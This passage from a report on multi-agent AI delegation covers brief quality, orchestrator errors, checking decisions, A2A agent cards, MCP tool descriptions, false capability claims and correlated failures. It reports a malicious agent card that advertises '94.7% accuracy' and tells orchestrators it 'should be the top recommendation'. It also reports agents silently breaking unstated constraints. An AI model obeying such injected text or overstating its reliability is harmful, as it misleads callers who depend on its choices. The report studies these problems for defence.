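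Information was lost between models 29 times in 126 builds, and 24 of those losses came from a single task, reviewing documents for policy breaches. In one build, the orchestrator, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The coding agent guessed three wrong field names, so the finished reviewer never received the contracts. It still scored 0.37 out of 1, not far below the 0.50 of another build whose brief had mentioned decoding the "file data". A customer could not tell from such a score that the reviewer had no contract text to review.

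On that task, builds that lost information in the hand-off averaged 0.18, and the others averaged 0.44. Part of that gap probably reflects differences in the models' ability, because weaker models lost the field name more often. GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18 builds, while Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never did. The problem disappeared when Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ran in their makers' own harnesses, where the agent that reads the interface also writes the code. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the coding agent the interface as a file. That would fix this omission whatever the orchestrator writes, but this kind of fix requires somebody to know in advance which detail matters.

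Developers have drawn up lists of what a brief should contain. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an account of its Research product, recommends an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions of Research allowed briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker researched the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. GitHub, describing its command-line programming assistant Copilot CLI, adds what the user asked and what the main agent already knows. If the brief had included those two items, the law firm's worker would have known about the amendment and the late delivery.

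### Questions the orchestrator corrects by mistake

A longer brief helps only if the details the orchestrator adds are true. The orchestrator is most likely to get them wrong when a question concerns something that happened after its training ended. *Lost in Delegation*, from November 2026, tested this case by asking four models about the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' economic growth and the launch years of products. For each subject, some facts dated from before the models' training cutoffs and others from after.

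Each model worked in four ways: from memory, as a single agent with web search, as an orchestrator that had to delegate every item, and as an orchestrator that could choose whether to delegate. The orchestrators had no web search of their own. Workers ran on the same model as their orchestrator, so a less capable worker can't explain any loss of accuracy. The table gives average accuracy over all models and subjects.

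| Setup | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after it |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Delegation optional | 74% | 64% |
| Delegation required | 77% | 66% |

On average, delegation lowered accuracy slightly on older facts and by about ten percentage points on newer ones, but the effect varied widely between models. On questions about economic growth in 2025, GPT-5 got 89% right with direct search and 35% when it had to delegate. Qwen3-30B, the smallest of the four models, did better when it had to delegate than when it worked alone in six of eight conditions.

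Part of the loss came from details the orchestrators added to the questions. GPT-5 usually told its worker whether a title belonged to a book, a film or something else. When it had to delegate, that detail was right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for books published after its cutoff. When GPT-5 searched for the newer books itself, the details it added to its first query were right 63% of the time.

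A model that has never heard of a new novel can mistake its title for that of a song or film, as GPT-5 did with *The Night We Met*. GPT-5 also mistook *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, for a film, and asked its worker for the release year of the most notable film with that title. The worker's searches turned up evidence of the novel three times, but it had been told to find a film, so it guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave that as its final answer.

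Forbidding such additions would also rule out helpful ones. In another case, the orchestrator correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped the worker find the right book. The orchestrator would need to know which of its additions to trust, but models often lack this kind of discrimination when they judge their own chances of success. Sending the user's original question along with the reworded one might let the worker notice a mismatch, but the study didn't test this. Its models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more careful with unfamiliar titles, though they will also face questions about things that happened after their training.

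### Whether the worker asks

A worker that notices a gap in its brief may be unable to ask about it while working. In Anthropic's Research system, as of mid-2025, the lead agent waited for its workers to finish and couldn't steer them while they ran. A worker in that position can only stop early and return a question instead of a result. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends that every brief specify when to do this.

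Agents often don't ask about unclear instructions, even when they are free to. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and removed or blurred either the goal, the context or the constraints in the instructions. They tested five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, the task completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points. When a constraint was unclear or missing, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that stayed within the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points.

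The broken constraints are the more dangerous result for a caller, because the work still comes back finished. The 73-point fall is partly due to the test's design, since some of the available tools broke rules that the agent hadn't been told. The agent could still have asked what it was allowed to do.

To estimate how much the agents' questions could have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result under full instructions. This recovered unfinished work but left most of the constraint violations, which implies that the agents responsible for them mostly hadn't asked anything. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models, so developers may be able to change it without waiting for a better model. The tasks were requests from users, and the study didn't test whether workers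 treat an orchestrator's brief the same way.

Orchestrators also ask too few questions. The simulated customers in *AppSci-Bench* gave details only when asked, and Claude Opus 5 uncovered 65% of the requirements. People who attempted the same tasks averaged about 83%, typically by asking more than 20 questions. In 25 of the benchmark's builds, the output lacked fields the customer's system required. In 19 of those, the orchestrator had never learned what the fields were, so it could not have included them in its brief to the coding agent.

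### Accepting, checking or rejecting the result

An orchestrator usually receives a worker's conclusion without the work behind it, which makes failures harder to recover from. *Lost in Delegation* found that when websites refused access to a page, single agents still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% when the model had to delegate. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another site, but an orchestrator learns about it only if the worker reports it. In one case, the orchestrator told a worker to use the World Bank's website, which blocked the worker. The worker didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way.

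Telling workers to report pages they couldn't open had mixed results. When GPT-5 had to delegate questions about economic growth in 2025, the instruction raised its accuracy from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it reached alone. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 73% to 64%.

Orchestrators rarely rejected a correct answer outright. In one case, a worker correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, and its orchestrator overruled it in favour of 2022. More often, orchestrators sent the same task out again, after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones. A second opinion can be useful, but in these cases the orchestrator already had the correct answer.

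Whether to pay for a check depends on its price and on what it could change. A check is worth buying only if

expected loss without it − expected loss with it > price of the check.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests models on 324 scenarios in which the best choice can be calculated exactly. Each scenario states how reliable an imperfect partner is and what every action costs. The model then makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on the partner, test it, help it or take over the work. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62% and Qwen3.8 27B in 57%.

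In one scenario, six of the seven models tested a junior researcher, although the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. Unnecessary tests like this were common. In 32 scenarios where testing a partner before the work began wasn't worthwhile, Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests by all seven models, 61 would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. Skipping a worthwhile test was rarer, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of 42 scenarios.

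Some models also reacted in the right direction but too strongly. The cheapest choice was to keep the ordinary contract after a partner succeeded at a job and to switch to one that rewarded performance after a partner failed. Gemini and Sonnet instead bought the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one, with a guarantee, after a failure.

All this checking seems to conflict with the results from Shekkizhar and colleagues' agent networks, where no agent returned to a source to test a peer's factual claim. One difference is that Chu and Huang list tests, each with a price, among the available actions. Sonnet bought an audit of its partner in all seven scenarios where that was the best move. In seven matching scenarios, it could have learned about the partner through how it divided the work, but it never did. Models may be more likely to use a check that a system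 offers than to think of one themselves.

These scenarios supply probabilities that a real orchestrator would have to guess, so its decisions are probably worse. Better estimates alone might not improve those decisions much. When Chu and Huang gave the models exact, up-to-date probabilities in 24 of the scenarios, Haiku corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones.

### Putting the pieces together

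When several workers contribute, the orchestrator has to combine their results as well as judge them. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators of workers on 400 tasks of eight kinds. The orchestrators couldn't use tools or do the tasks themselves. A judge model scored how well each one divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Combining consistently scored lowest, and its scores dropped most for writing long surveys from several papers and for filling in tables from web searches.

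This ordering makes sense because an orchestrator can divide a task using little more than the request, but to combine results it must reconcile pieces whose sources it hasn't read. If one of the law firm's workers calls the client "the Supplier" and another calls it "Party B", the orchestrator has to identify that two obligations fall on the same company. The scores probably exaggerate how hard it is to combine results, though, because mistakes from the earlier stages carry over into the last one. If an orchestrator assigned the wrong parts, it will be hard to make a good survey from them.

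Gao and colleagues had a model summarise earlier runs into notes on useful procedures, small tricks and each worker's strengths, then gave the notes to the orchestrator. With these notes, GPT-5.4's score on long surveys rose from 48.2 to 54.7. Removing the notes on workers' strengths lowered scores the most, by an average of 2.5 points across the four kinds of task they tested.

### Whether dividing the task helps

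These losses would matter less if dividing a task reliably improved the result. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using 260 configurations that covered six benchmarks, three model families and five arrangements, including a single agent. They kept the prompts, tools and total computation the same, so only the arrangement and the model varied.

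The effect of using several agents instead of one ranged from a gain of 80.8% to a loss of 70.0%. These are relative changes, so a gain of 80% would raise a success rate from 30% to 54%. The largest gain came when an orchestrator directed the agents in financial analysis, which splits into separate questions. The largest loss came in a planning game in which each step constrains the next. Every arrangement with several agents did at least 39% worse there than a single agent. Kim and colleagues describe this loss as a "coordination tax", because a team has to compress into messages what a single agent would remember.

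How well a single agent did alone best predicted whether extra agents would help. In an earlier version of the study, adding agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. In the published version, such a threshold correctly predicted the effect in 94% of further configurations on two software benchmarks. The study presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal principle. That caution seems right, since Qwen3-30B in *Lost in Delegation* answered 82% of the older Nobel questions correctly alone and 100% when it had to delegate.

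These results may seem to contradict Anthropic's report that a team with Claude Opus 4 in charge and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. One task in the test was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, which divides neatly by company. The single agent searched one step at a time and failed to find the answer.

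In the controlled comparison, a team had to share the budget of a single agent, whereas Anthropic's teams use nearly four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as its single agents. Its single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about fifteen times as many. Anthropic says the teams work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. Dividing a task may therefore help mainly by letting a system do more work than fits in one context window. Testing whether the division itself helps would require giving a single agent the same budget as a team, perhaps over several successive contexts, and Anthropic doesn't report such a test. It does say that tasks with many dependencies between agents are a poor fit for teams, and that most coding has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

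GitHub improved Copilot CLI by making it delegate less. Its main agent had been handing over simple jobs and waiting while workers repeated searches or tried file paths that no longer existed. GitHub told it to do narrow jobs itself and delegate only broad or parallel work. In a test on live users, failed tool calls per session fell by 23%, and waiting time in the slowest sessions fell by 5%. Fewer handovers should mean fewer tool calls, so the drop in failures doesn't show that the remaining calls became more reliable. The more useful result is that quality did not fall, which suggests that much of the earlier delegation was unnecessary. But GitHub doesn't say how it measured quality, and like Anthropic it is reporting on its own product.

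A badly divided task can fail even when each worker does its part correctly. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes plans that fail although every step goes as instructed, because the planner overestimated how likely those steps were to produce the evidence it needed. Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, found that delegation also requires a capable model. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the company's software with six models on 22 tasks, in which delegation became reliable enough to use only with the two strongest models.

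Strong models are also the most likely to complete a task alone. A company whose best model already completes most of its tasks has little to gain from splitting them between models, unless a job is too large for one context window or its parts can run at the same time. A company with a weaker model could gain more, but its orchestrator is more likely to leave out a detail the worker needs.

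## Published capability claims in tool descriptions and agent cards

An orchestrator that calls someone else's tool or agent may have little information about it beyond the description its owner published. Relying on that description means assuming the tool or agent can do what the owner claims. The MCP and A2A protocols determine what these descriptions contain.

### Tool definitions

In MCP, a program called a server offers tools, and an application first asks it for a list of them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, each entry has a name, a prose description and a schema for the inputs, which lists the fields and their types. The publisher can also add a schema for the output, in which case the server must return results that match it and the application should check that they do. In one of the specification's examples, a weather tool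 takes a location as text and returns the temperature and humidity as numbers and the conditions as text. A wrong temperature would pass the check as long as it was a number.

Optional *annotations* indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is harmless and whether it reaches outside its local environment (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026, *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*). Knowing that a repeated request would not pay the bill twice would let the agent in the earlier payment example safely try again. But applications must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and no annotation covers how often the tool gives the right answer. The titles on the Model Context Protocol project's list of proposed annotations mention preflight checks, sensitivity and model preferences, but not success rates.

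Since July 2026, each list of tools has also carried a lifetime, which is five minutes in the specification's example. The changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) calls this a "freshness hint" that lets an application reuse its stored copy. When the lifetime expires, the application fetches the list again and gets the same description, even if nobody has tested the tool for a year.

### An agent card, field by field

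An A2A agent publishes a small structured file, called a card, at a fixed address on its provider's website. The current A2A specification defines 14 fields, eight of them required, and includes a sample card for a fictional route planner. The table shows the main fields.

| Field | In the sample card | What the caller learns |
|---|---|---|
| name, description | GeoSpatial Route Planner Agent, with a sentence on routes, traffic and maps | What the agent is for |
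| supportedInterfaces | Three web addresses, each with a message format and protocol version | Where and how to send a request |
| version | 1.2.0 | Which release of the agent this is |
| capabilities | Streaming and notifications | Which communication features work |
| defaultInputModes, defaultOutputModes | Structured data or text in; structured data or an image out | Which formats to use |
| skills | A route optimiser and a map generator | What work the agent offers |
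| provider (optional) | Example Geo Services Inc. | Who claims to run it |
| securitySchemes (optional) | Sign-in through Google | How to prove one's identity |
| signatures (optional) | One signature | Whether anyone has altered the card |

An agent card lists what the agent can do well under "skills", not in the field named "capabilities". Each skill has a name, a prose description, tags and sometimes sample requests. The sample card describes its route optimiser as calculating the optimal route given traffic, closures and the driver's preferences. One sample request is for a drive to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls.

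A caller can't tell from this card whether the route is optimal 99% or 60% of the time, or whether the agent does worse in cities with poor traffic data. The card also gives no evidence for the claim and no date for retesting it. Google Cloud's developer reference *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes skills as behaviours that the agent "is likely to succeed at", but the format has no field for the probability of success.

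Vague skill descriptions also make it harder to choose an agent. Li and Xie (2025) argue in *From Glue-Code to Protocols* that A2A's skill entries are less detailed than MCP's input schemas, so a caller matching a task to a prose description may match it wrongly. They offer no measurements. The current version of A2A still leaves the matching to the caller. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0* that it requires either a model's judgement or the caller's own routing table.

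Signing the card doesn't fill these gaps. To sign, the provider puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, and computes a signature with a private key. The caller puts its copy into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the text since, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a particular key signed this card. The caller must still decide, as Ghumare points out, whether to trust the organisation behind the key with the work. If a provider signs a card that overstates its summariser's skill, the card still passes the check.

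### Akerlof's used cars

Mittal argues that these missing fields could cause individual bad choices and also drive good providers out of the market. The argument comes from economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars.

Suppose four owners offer cars that look alike. Each car is worth 25% more to a buyer than to its owner, so all four should be sold. Sellers know which cars are good but buyers don't, so buyers offer what the average car on sale is worth to them.

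| Value to their owners of the cars on sale | What buyers offer | Who withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 | $6,250 | The owner of the $8,000 car |
| $2,000, $4,000, $6,000 | $5,000 | The owner of the $6,000 car |
| $2,000, $4,000 | $3,750 | The owner of the $4,000 car |
| $2,000 | $2,500 | Nobody |

Only the worst car is sold. In Akerlof's own version even that sale disappears. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a buyer values a car at 1.5 times its quality. At a price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values that average at

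1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*,

which is less than the price, whatever the price is.

In Mittal's version, good providers mostly stop trying instead of leaving. Suppose one kind of summariser is right 92% of the time and another 55% (the rates in a simulation Mittal runs). Advertising is free, so the worse provider can copy any wording the better one uses, and callers trust both equally. If the two kinds are equally common, callers expect 73.5% of summaries to be right.

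An example with invented prices shows the incentive. Callers pay one cent per summary for each percentage point of expected reliability, and being right 92% of the time costs a provider 20 cents more per summary than being right 55% of the time. With equal numbers of each kind of provider, both receive 73.5 cents, but the reliable ones keep 20 cents less. A single provider hardly affects the average, so it gains by switching to the cheaper model. Once all of them have switched, callers pay 55 cents. If they had all stayed reliable and callers had known it, each would have received 92 cents and kept 72 after the extra expense.

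Good providers might also withdraw, as the car owners did, but Mittal's appendix shows that they stay if the average price still beats their alternatives. Hidden quality therefore empties a market of good agents only if reliability costs money or reliable providers can earn more elsewhere.

### Making false claims cost more than they gain

Mittal's first remedy is to replace the bare claim with a detailed one. Instead of listing "summarises indemnification clauses", an agent would publish that it is right about 91% of the time on a named test of a stated size and date, that its accuracy falls beyond roughly 8,000 tokens, and that the figure applies to version 3.2 and expires after thirty days. Mittal proposes putting these details in extra fields on A2A cards and in MCP annotations, which applications already have to distrust when they come from unknown servers. The evidence matters most,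 because anyone can publish an accuracy figure, and putting it in these fields doesn't make it more credible if nobody can check it.

A caller can also test providers on tasks with known answers before giving them real work. Suppose the law firm sends each provider ten contracts and requires at least nine correct summaries. If errors are independent, a summariser that is right 92% of the time passes in 81% of attempts, and one that is right 55% of the time passes in about 2%. If every attempt costs the same, the weaker provider would have to spend about 35 times as much, on average, to pass.

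That difference in cost is what the remedies depend on. Let *g* be what a weak provider gains when callers mistake it for a strong one, and *c* the extra cost of keeping up the pretence. If passing the test costs honest providers nothing, honest advertising pays when

*c* > *g*.

With the prices above, *g* is 92 − 55 = 37 cents per summary. If proving themselves costs honest providers 5 cents per summary, a pretender pays those 5 cents too, so the extra cost to a pretender need only exceed 32 cents. The proof must cost honest providers no more than the 37 cents it gains them, or they won't bother with it.

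Some weak providers could avoid the cost. A provider can keep trying if attempts are free or if it can return under a new name after failing. One that recognises the test contracts could use an expensive model for those and a cheap one for real contracts. Mittal concedes that where nobody can build a credible test, or where identities don't last, the problem may have no solution within a protocol.

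Callers would waste money if each ran the same tests, so Mittal suggests *attestation*, in which an independent evaluator tests the agent once and signs the result. Callers then have to trust the evaluator, who may be careless or paid by the provider. Mittal therefore wants evaluators to publish reproducible transcripts in a public log and post a bond that compensates callers if a rerun shows inflated results. Callers can also stop relying on an evaluator whose predictions turn out too high. These checks would expose invented results, but they could miss a biased choice of tests. For example, an evaluator might honestly report 91% after testing the summariser only on short, ordinary contracts.

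The last remedy is *reputation*, a shared record of how past jobs turned out. A provider caught in a false claim loses future income worth roughly

δ/(1 − δ) × *p* × *g*,

where δ is how much a provider values the next period's income relative to this period's, and *p* is the chance of detection in each period. If δ is 0.9, the loss exceeds *g* only when the chance of detection is above about 11%. Callers may well detect silent failures less often than that. Reputation can also favour whoever arrived first, and a dishonest provider can create false identities to vouch for it.

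Old evidence needs an expiry date because a provider can change the model behind an agent card without changing the card. Mittal's thirty-day limit would reduce the harm, but a provider that switched models on the second day could still rely on the old result for four weeks. Mittal also wants any version change to cancel earlier evidence. That works if the provider reports the change, but a provider that wants to hide it can leave "1.2.0" on the card. Callers would then have to discover the change from new tests or worse results.

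### Whether agents form such a market

Mittal's formal model assumes that each provider knows how reliable it is. Yet Mittal also says that false claims typically come from AI models that sincerely misjudge themselves, which fits the overconfidence found in experiments. If neither side knows the quality, Akerlof's argument doesn't apply as it stands, because an owner who doesn't know that a car is good has no reason to withdraw it from sale.

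The two descriptions can both be right if the seller is the company and not the model. A company can learn its summariser's success rate by running it on a few hundred contracts, regardless of the model's own estimate. But a company that skips this test knows little more than its callers do. A penalty for false claims won't deter a provider that believes its own claim, although it might persuade the provider to check first. Test tasks reveal a weak agent whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

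The lemons argument also depends on callers being unable to observe quality. A caller that orders a bug fix can often run the program's tests within minutes and switch providers if they fail. A law firm may not discover a misread indemnity until its client is in a dispute, perhaps years later. The argument is therefore more convincing for legal summaries than for code.

An A2A card can name its provider, and a caller may already know that company by reputation or from hiring it before. Mittal's proof that the market can't tell good agents from bad doesn't account for this, because it assumes that callers judge an advertisement only by its content.

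Mittal states that current agent protocols have none of the three remedies. That is true of the three Mittal compares (MCP, A2A and function calling), but *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) describes an exception. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, includes one registry for feedback on agents and another for reports from independent validators. Validators can rerun a task with their own money at stake or supply cryptographic evidence about the computation. Such evidence could expose a provider that has secretly swapped its model, but it would not reveal that a model is weak if the model ran as promised.

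Commercial systems may lag behind the drafts. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which companies already use to run agents, has a registry with search, access control and audit logs. According to Kang and Diponegoro, it has no reputation scores and doesn't verify capabilities.

When the team that builds a summariser and the team that uses it work for the same company, the builders may have no incentive to exaggerate. They may still make false claims, either by describing a skill they never tested or by replacing the model without updating an accurate description. Expiry dates and test tasks would help with both problems, but bonds and public reputations would probably not be worth the effort.

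No measurements show that the decline is happening. Mittal presents the paper as conceptual and supports it with proofs and a simulation. In the simulation, nearly all providers stop investing in reliability within a few rounds when claims are free, and about 58% keep investing when pretending costs 1.5 times what it gains. The simulation used no language models, and Mittal chose the reliabilities, so it illustrates the proofs but doesn't test them. To show that confident errors are common, Mittal cites published benchmarks from 2022 and 2023. These compare models and tasks, but supporting the argument would require comparing what providers advertise with what they deliver.

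### What researchers have found in published descriptions

Few agent cards are public so far. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two people read each one and judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for an agent called Einstein, advertised "94.7% accuracy" and included an instruction that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. An orchestrator's model reads that text when choosing an agent, so the sentence could act as a command as well as an advertisement.

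The two readers judged only the cards' text and never ran the agents, so they would have counted a modest, well-written card as harmless even if its agent couldn't do the job. The 9% of cards they distrusted is therefore an estimate of how many look manipulative, and the share with false claims could be higher or lower.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tested whether language models could screen the cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 untrustworthy ones and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half the harmless cards, which would exclude many legitimate agents.

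Their classification treats unsupported performance figures as a possible attempt to influence the orchestrator's choice. This is a sensible security precaution, but the card has no dedicated field for evidence, so an honest provider that adds its measured accuracy to the description may look more suspicious than one that publishes no figure. A link to the test results, through the card's optional documentation address, would at least give a careful caller something to check.

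Accurate descriptions can also be hard to use. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of MCP servers, evaluates descriptions on accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness. It found that repeated names and overlapping descriptions were common defects, which make it hard for a model to choose between two tools. According to the study, a good description also explains when to prefer one tool over another.

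An operator can replace publishers' tool descriptions with its own. *Cartograph* (Agyemang, Agyare and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sits between an agent and 22 servers with 374 tools. The operator generates and signs a description of each tool. When the agent describes a task, an embedding model finds the tools whose descriptions match it most closely. On 49 requests that the researchers wrote, the right tool ranked first 45% of the time and in the top five 82% of the time, compared with 59% in the top five for a keyword search.

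Those results used descriptions from a simple template, which left some tools with descriptions that the search could not tell apart. New descriptions written by a language model fixed this, but mixing the two styles could make the right tool less likely to appear in the top five results. The tools themselves had not changed, so wording alone affected which ones an agent would see. This effect was on the automatic search, which narrows the options before any language model chooses among them.

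When the operator writes the tool descriptions, a publisher can't copy an advertisement straight into the search. The descriptions may still repeat the publisher's exaggerations, because the operator's model can use the publisher's text as a hint. Writing a description also doesn't involve testing the tool, and an operator that has never run a summariser can't know how often it is right. The poor results of DecisionBench's curated profiles suggest that compiling other people's claims doesn't replace testing either.

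### The more formal descriptions of the 2000s

Developers have tried much stricter descriptions before. OWL-S, a language from the 2000s for describing web services, could express what had to be true before a call and what the call would change. For example, a flight-booking service could be described as requiring the caller to hold a valid payment card, with a successful call charging the card and reserving a seat. The terms came from shared vocabularies with formal definitions, so a program could work out, without interpreting prose, that a service selling cars would suit someone looking for a vehicle.

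Mittal says that OWL-S and similar languages were too formal to be widely adopted. That explanation is plausible, although Mittal gives no evidence for it. Each provider had to translate its service description into the formal language, and the translation was useful only if callers used compatible vocabularies. Language models have since reduced the need for this translation because they can match "car" to "vehicle" in ordinary prose, though they may misread it.

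Even if every service had adopted OWL-S, callers would still have lacked the success rates that today's agent cards omit. OWL-S preconditions and effects describe what happens when a service works, but a caller choosing between two summarisers needs to know how often each one works. Mittal's descriptors address that question with far simpler notation, but most of the work is in gathering the evidence. For a legal summariser, somebody has to collect contracts, pay lawyers to judge the summaries, and repeat the process whenever the model changes.

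Few providers have taken even the first step of publishing a card. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, estimates that this takes about twenty minutes. Lane's survey of companies offering programming interfaces got answers from 20,185 hosts but found only 65 providers with a card. Fifteen of those providers had left it at an address that A2A abandoned in 2025, where current software won't look for it. Lane blames the lack of any tool that would have warned them.

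## How reliable a chain is when its components fail together

Even if every component came with an accurate success rate, someone would still have to work out how often the whole chain succeeds. The usual method is to multiply. In the contract-reading example, the extractor is right on 95% of contracts, and the summariser is right on 90% when it receives correct clauses. Together they are right on

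0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

of contracts and wrong on the other 14.5%. If the checker stops 80% of the wrong summaries, 0.145 × 0.20 = 2.9% of contracts end with a wrong summary. But a checker with the same blind spots as the other two models might stop only 20%. In that case 0.145 × 0.80 = 11.6% of contracts end with a wrong summary, four times as many.

These calculations assume *independence*, meaning one component's success or failure doesn't change the probability that another succeeds. Suppose the firm measured the summariser's 90% on a mixture of contracts whose clauses lawyers had corrected. The 85.5% then holds only if the contracts the extractor gets right are no easier to summarise than the rest. The 2.9% also depends on the firm's untested belief that the checker catches 80% of this chain's errors.

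*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) examines this assumption for agents that each have a behavioural contract, a checkable statement of what the agent must do. An earlier version of the framework multiplied the agents' success rates. It assumed, but did not test, that once a handover is valid, nothing else about the upstream agent's work affects the downstream agent's chance of success.

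Components can fail together without communicating, because some tasks are harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example with repeated attempts by a single model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.73¹⁰ = 96% of them. The model's measured success rates on the individual problems imply only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a small, old model, and a stronger one would consistently fail on fewer of these problems. But any model whose success rate varies widely between tasks will gain less from extra attempts than it would if its failures were independent.

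### Why shared failures can help or hurt

Suppose two components are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and let *c* be the amount by which the chance that both are right exceeds *p*₁*p*₂. Then

P(both right) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *c*

P(both wrong) = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) + *c*.

The same *c* appears in both lines because each component's own success rate is fixed. If the two are right together more often, they must also be wrong together more often. When failures tend to coincide, *c* is positive. A positive *c* makes a chain more reliable if every stage must succeed, but makes a system less reliable if one component is supposed to cover for another.

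*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) shows the size of the effect for two components that are each right 80% of the time.

| The system fails when | Errors independent | Errors always shared |
|---|---|---|
| Either component is wrong | 36% | 20% |
| Both components are wrong | 4% | 20% |

The helpful effect of failing together also appears in data on people. Among the most accurate third of forecasters in a tournament, Beaumaster and Schrater found that three were all correct on 64.5% of questions, compared with the 55.5% expected if their errors were independent.

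The law firm's chain contains both kinds of link. In the best case for the extractor and summariser, the summariser would have failed anyway on every contract the extractor gets wrong. The pair is then right on 90% of contracts instead of 85.5%. But if the checker tends to miss the same errors and stops only a fifth of those that remain, 8% of contracts end with a wrong summary. With the same checker, the figure would be 11.6% if the extractor and summariser failed independently. The overlap between their failures therefore helps, but not enough to make up for the weaker check, since 8% is still nearly three times the 2.9% the firm expected.

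### Bounds that don't assume independence

It is possible to put limits on a chain's reliability without knowing anything about how its failures overlap. Suppose four stages each fail on ten of 100 contracts. If they all fail on the same ten, the chain is right on the other 90. If they fail on different contracts, 40 contracts go wrong and the chain is right on 60. No other arrangement gives a result outside that range. In general, for *m* stages with reliabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ,

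max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) ≤ P(all right) ≤ the smallest *p*ᵢ.

These are called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The lower bound is 1 minus the sum of the stages' failure rates, as if no two failures coincided. The upper bound holds because a chain can't succeed more often than its least reliable stage.

| Stages | Lower bound | Product | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, at 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.855 | 0.90 |
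| Four, at 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.656 | 0.90 |
| Four, at 0.75 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.75 |
| Ten, at 0.90 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.90 |

A lower bound of zero means that separate tests of the stages can't rule out the chain failing every time, even if that is unlikely. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the bound for a chain of *m* stages is zero whenever their average reliability is 1 − 1/*m* or less. A long chain therefore needs very reliable stages before their separate scores guarantee any reliability for the whole chain.

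In all four rows, the product is closer to the lower bound than to the upper one, so a firm that multiplies success rates will usually get a cautious estimate for a chain in which every stage must succeed. For backups, multiplying failure rates gives an estimate near the optimistic end of the range. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, the share that both miss can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and multiplying gives 1%.

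### Two agents on 18,000 tasks

To find out where real systems fall within such a range, Bhardwaj and colleagues gave pairs of agents 18,000 tasks, or "missions", like those shops and banks might automate. These included adding up orders, applying refund rules and checking payments against limits and watchlists. One agent passed its work to the other, and ordinary code checked whether each had met its contract, so no model's judgement could affect the scores. The first agent always ran on mistral-small-24b. The second ran on the same model, a smaller one from the same company, or one from a different company. Each pairing had 6,000 missions.

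| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, as a share of missions with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-small-24b (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
| ministral-8b (same company) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| gemma-3-12b-it (different company) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.5% |

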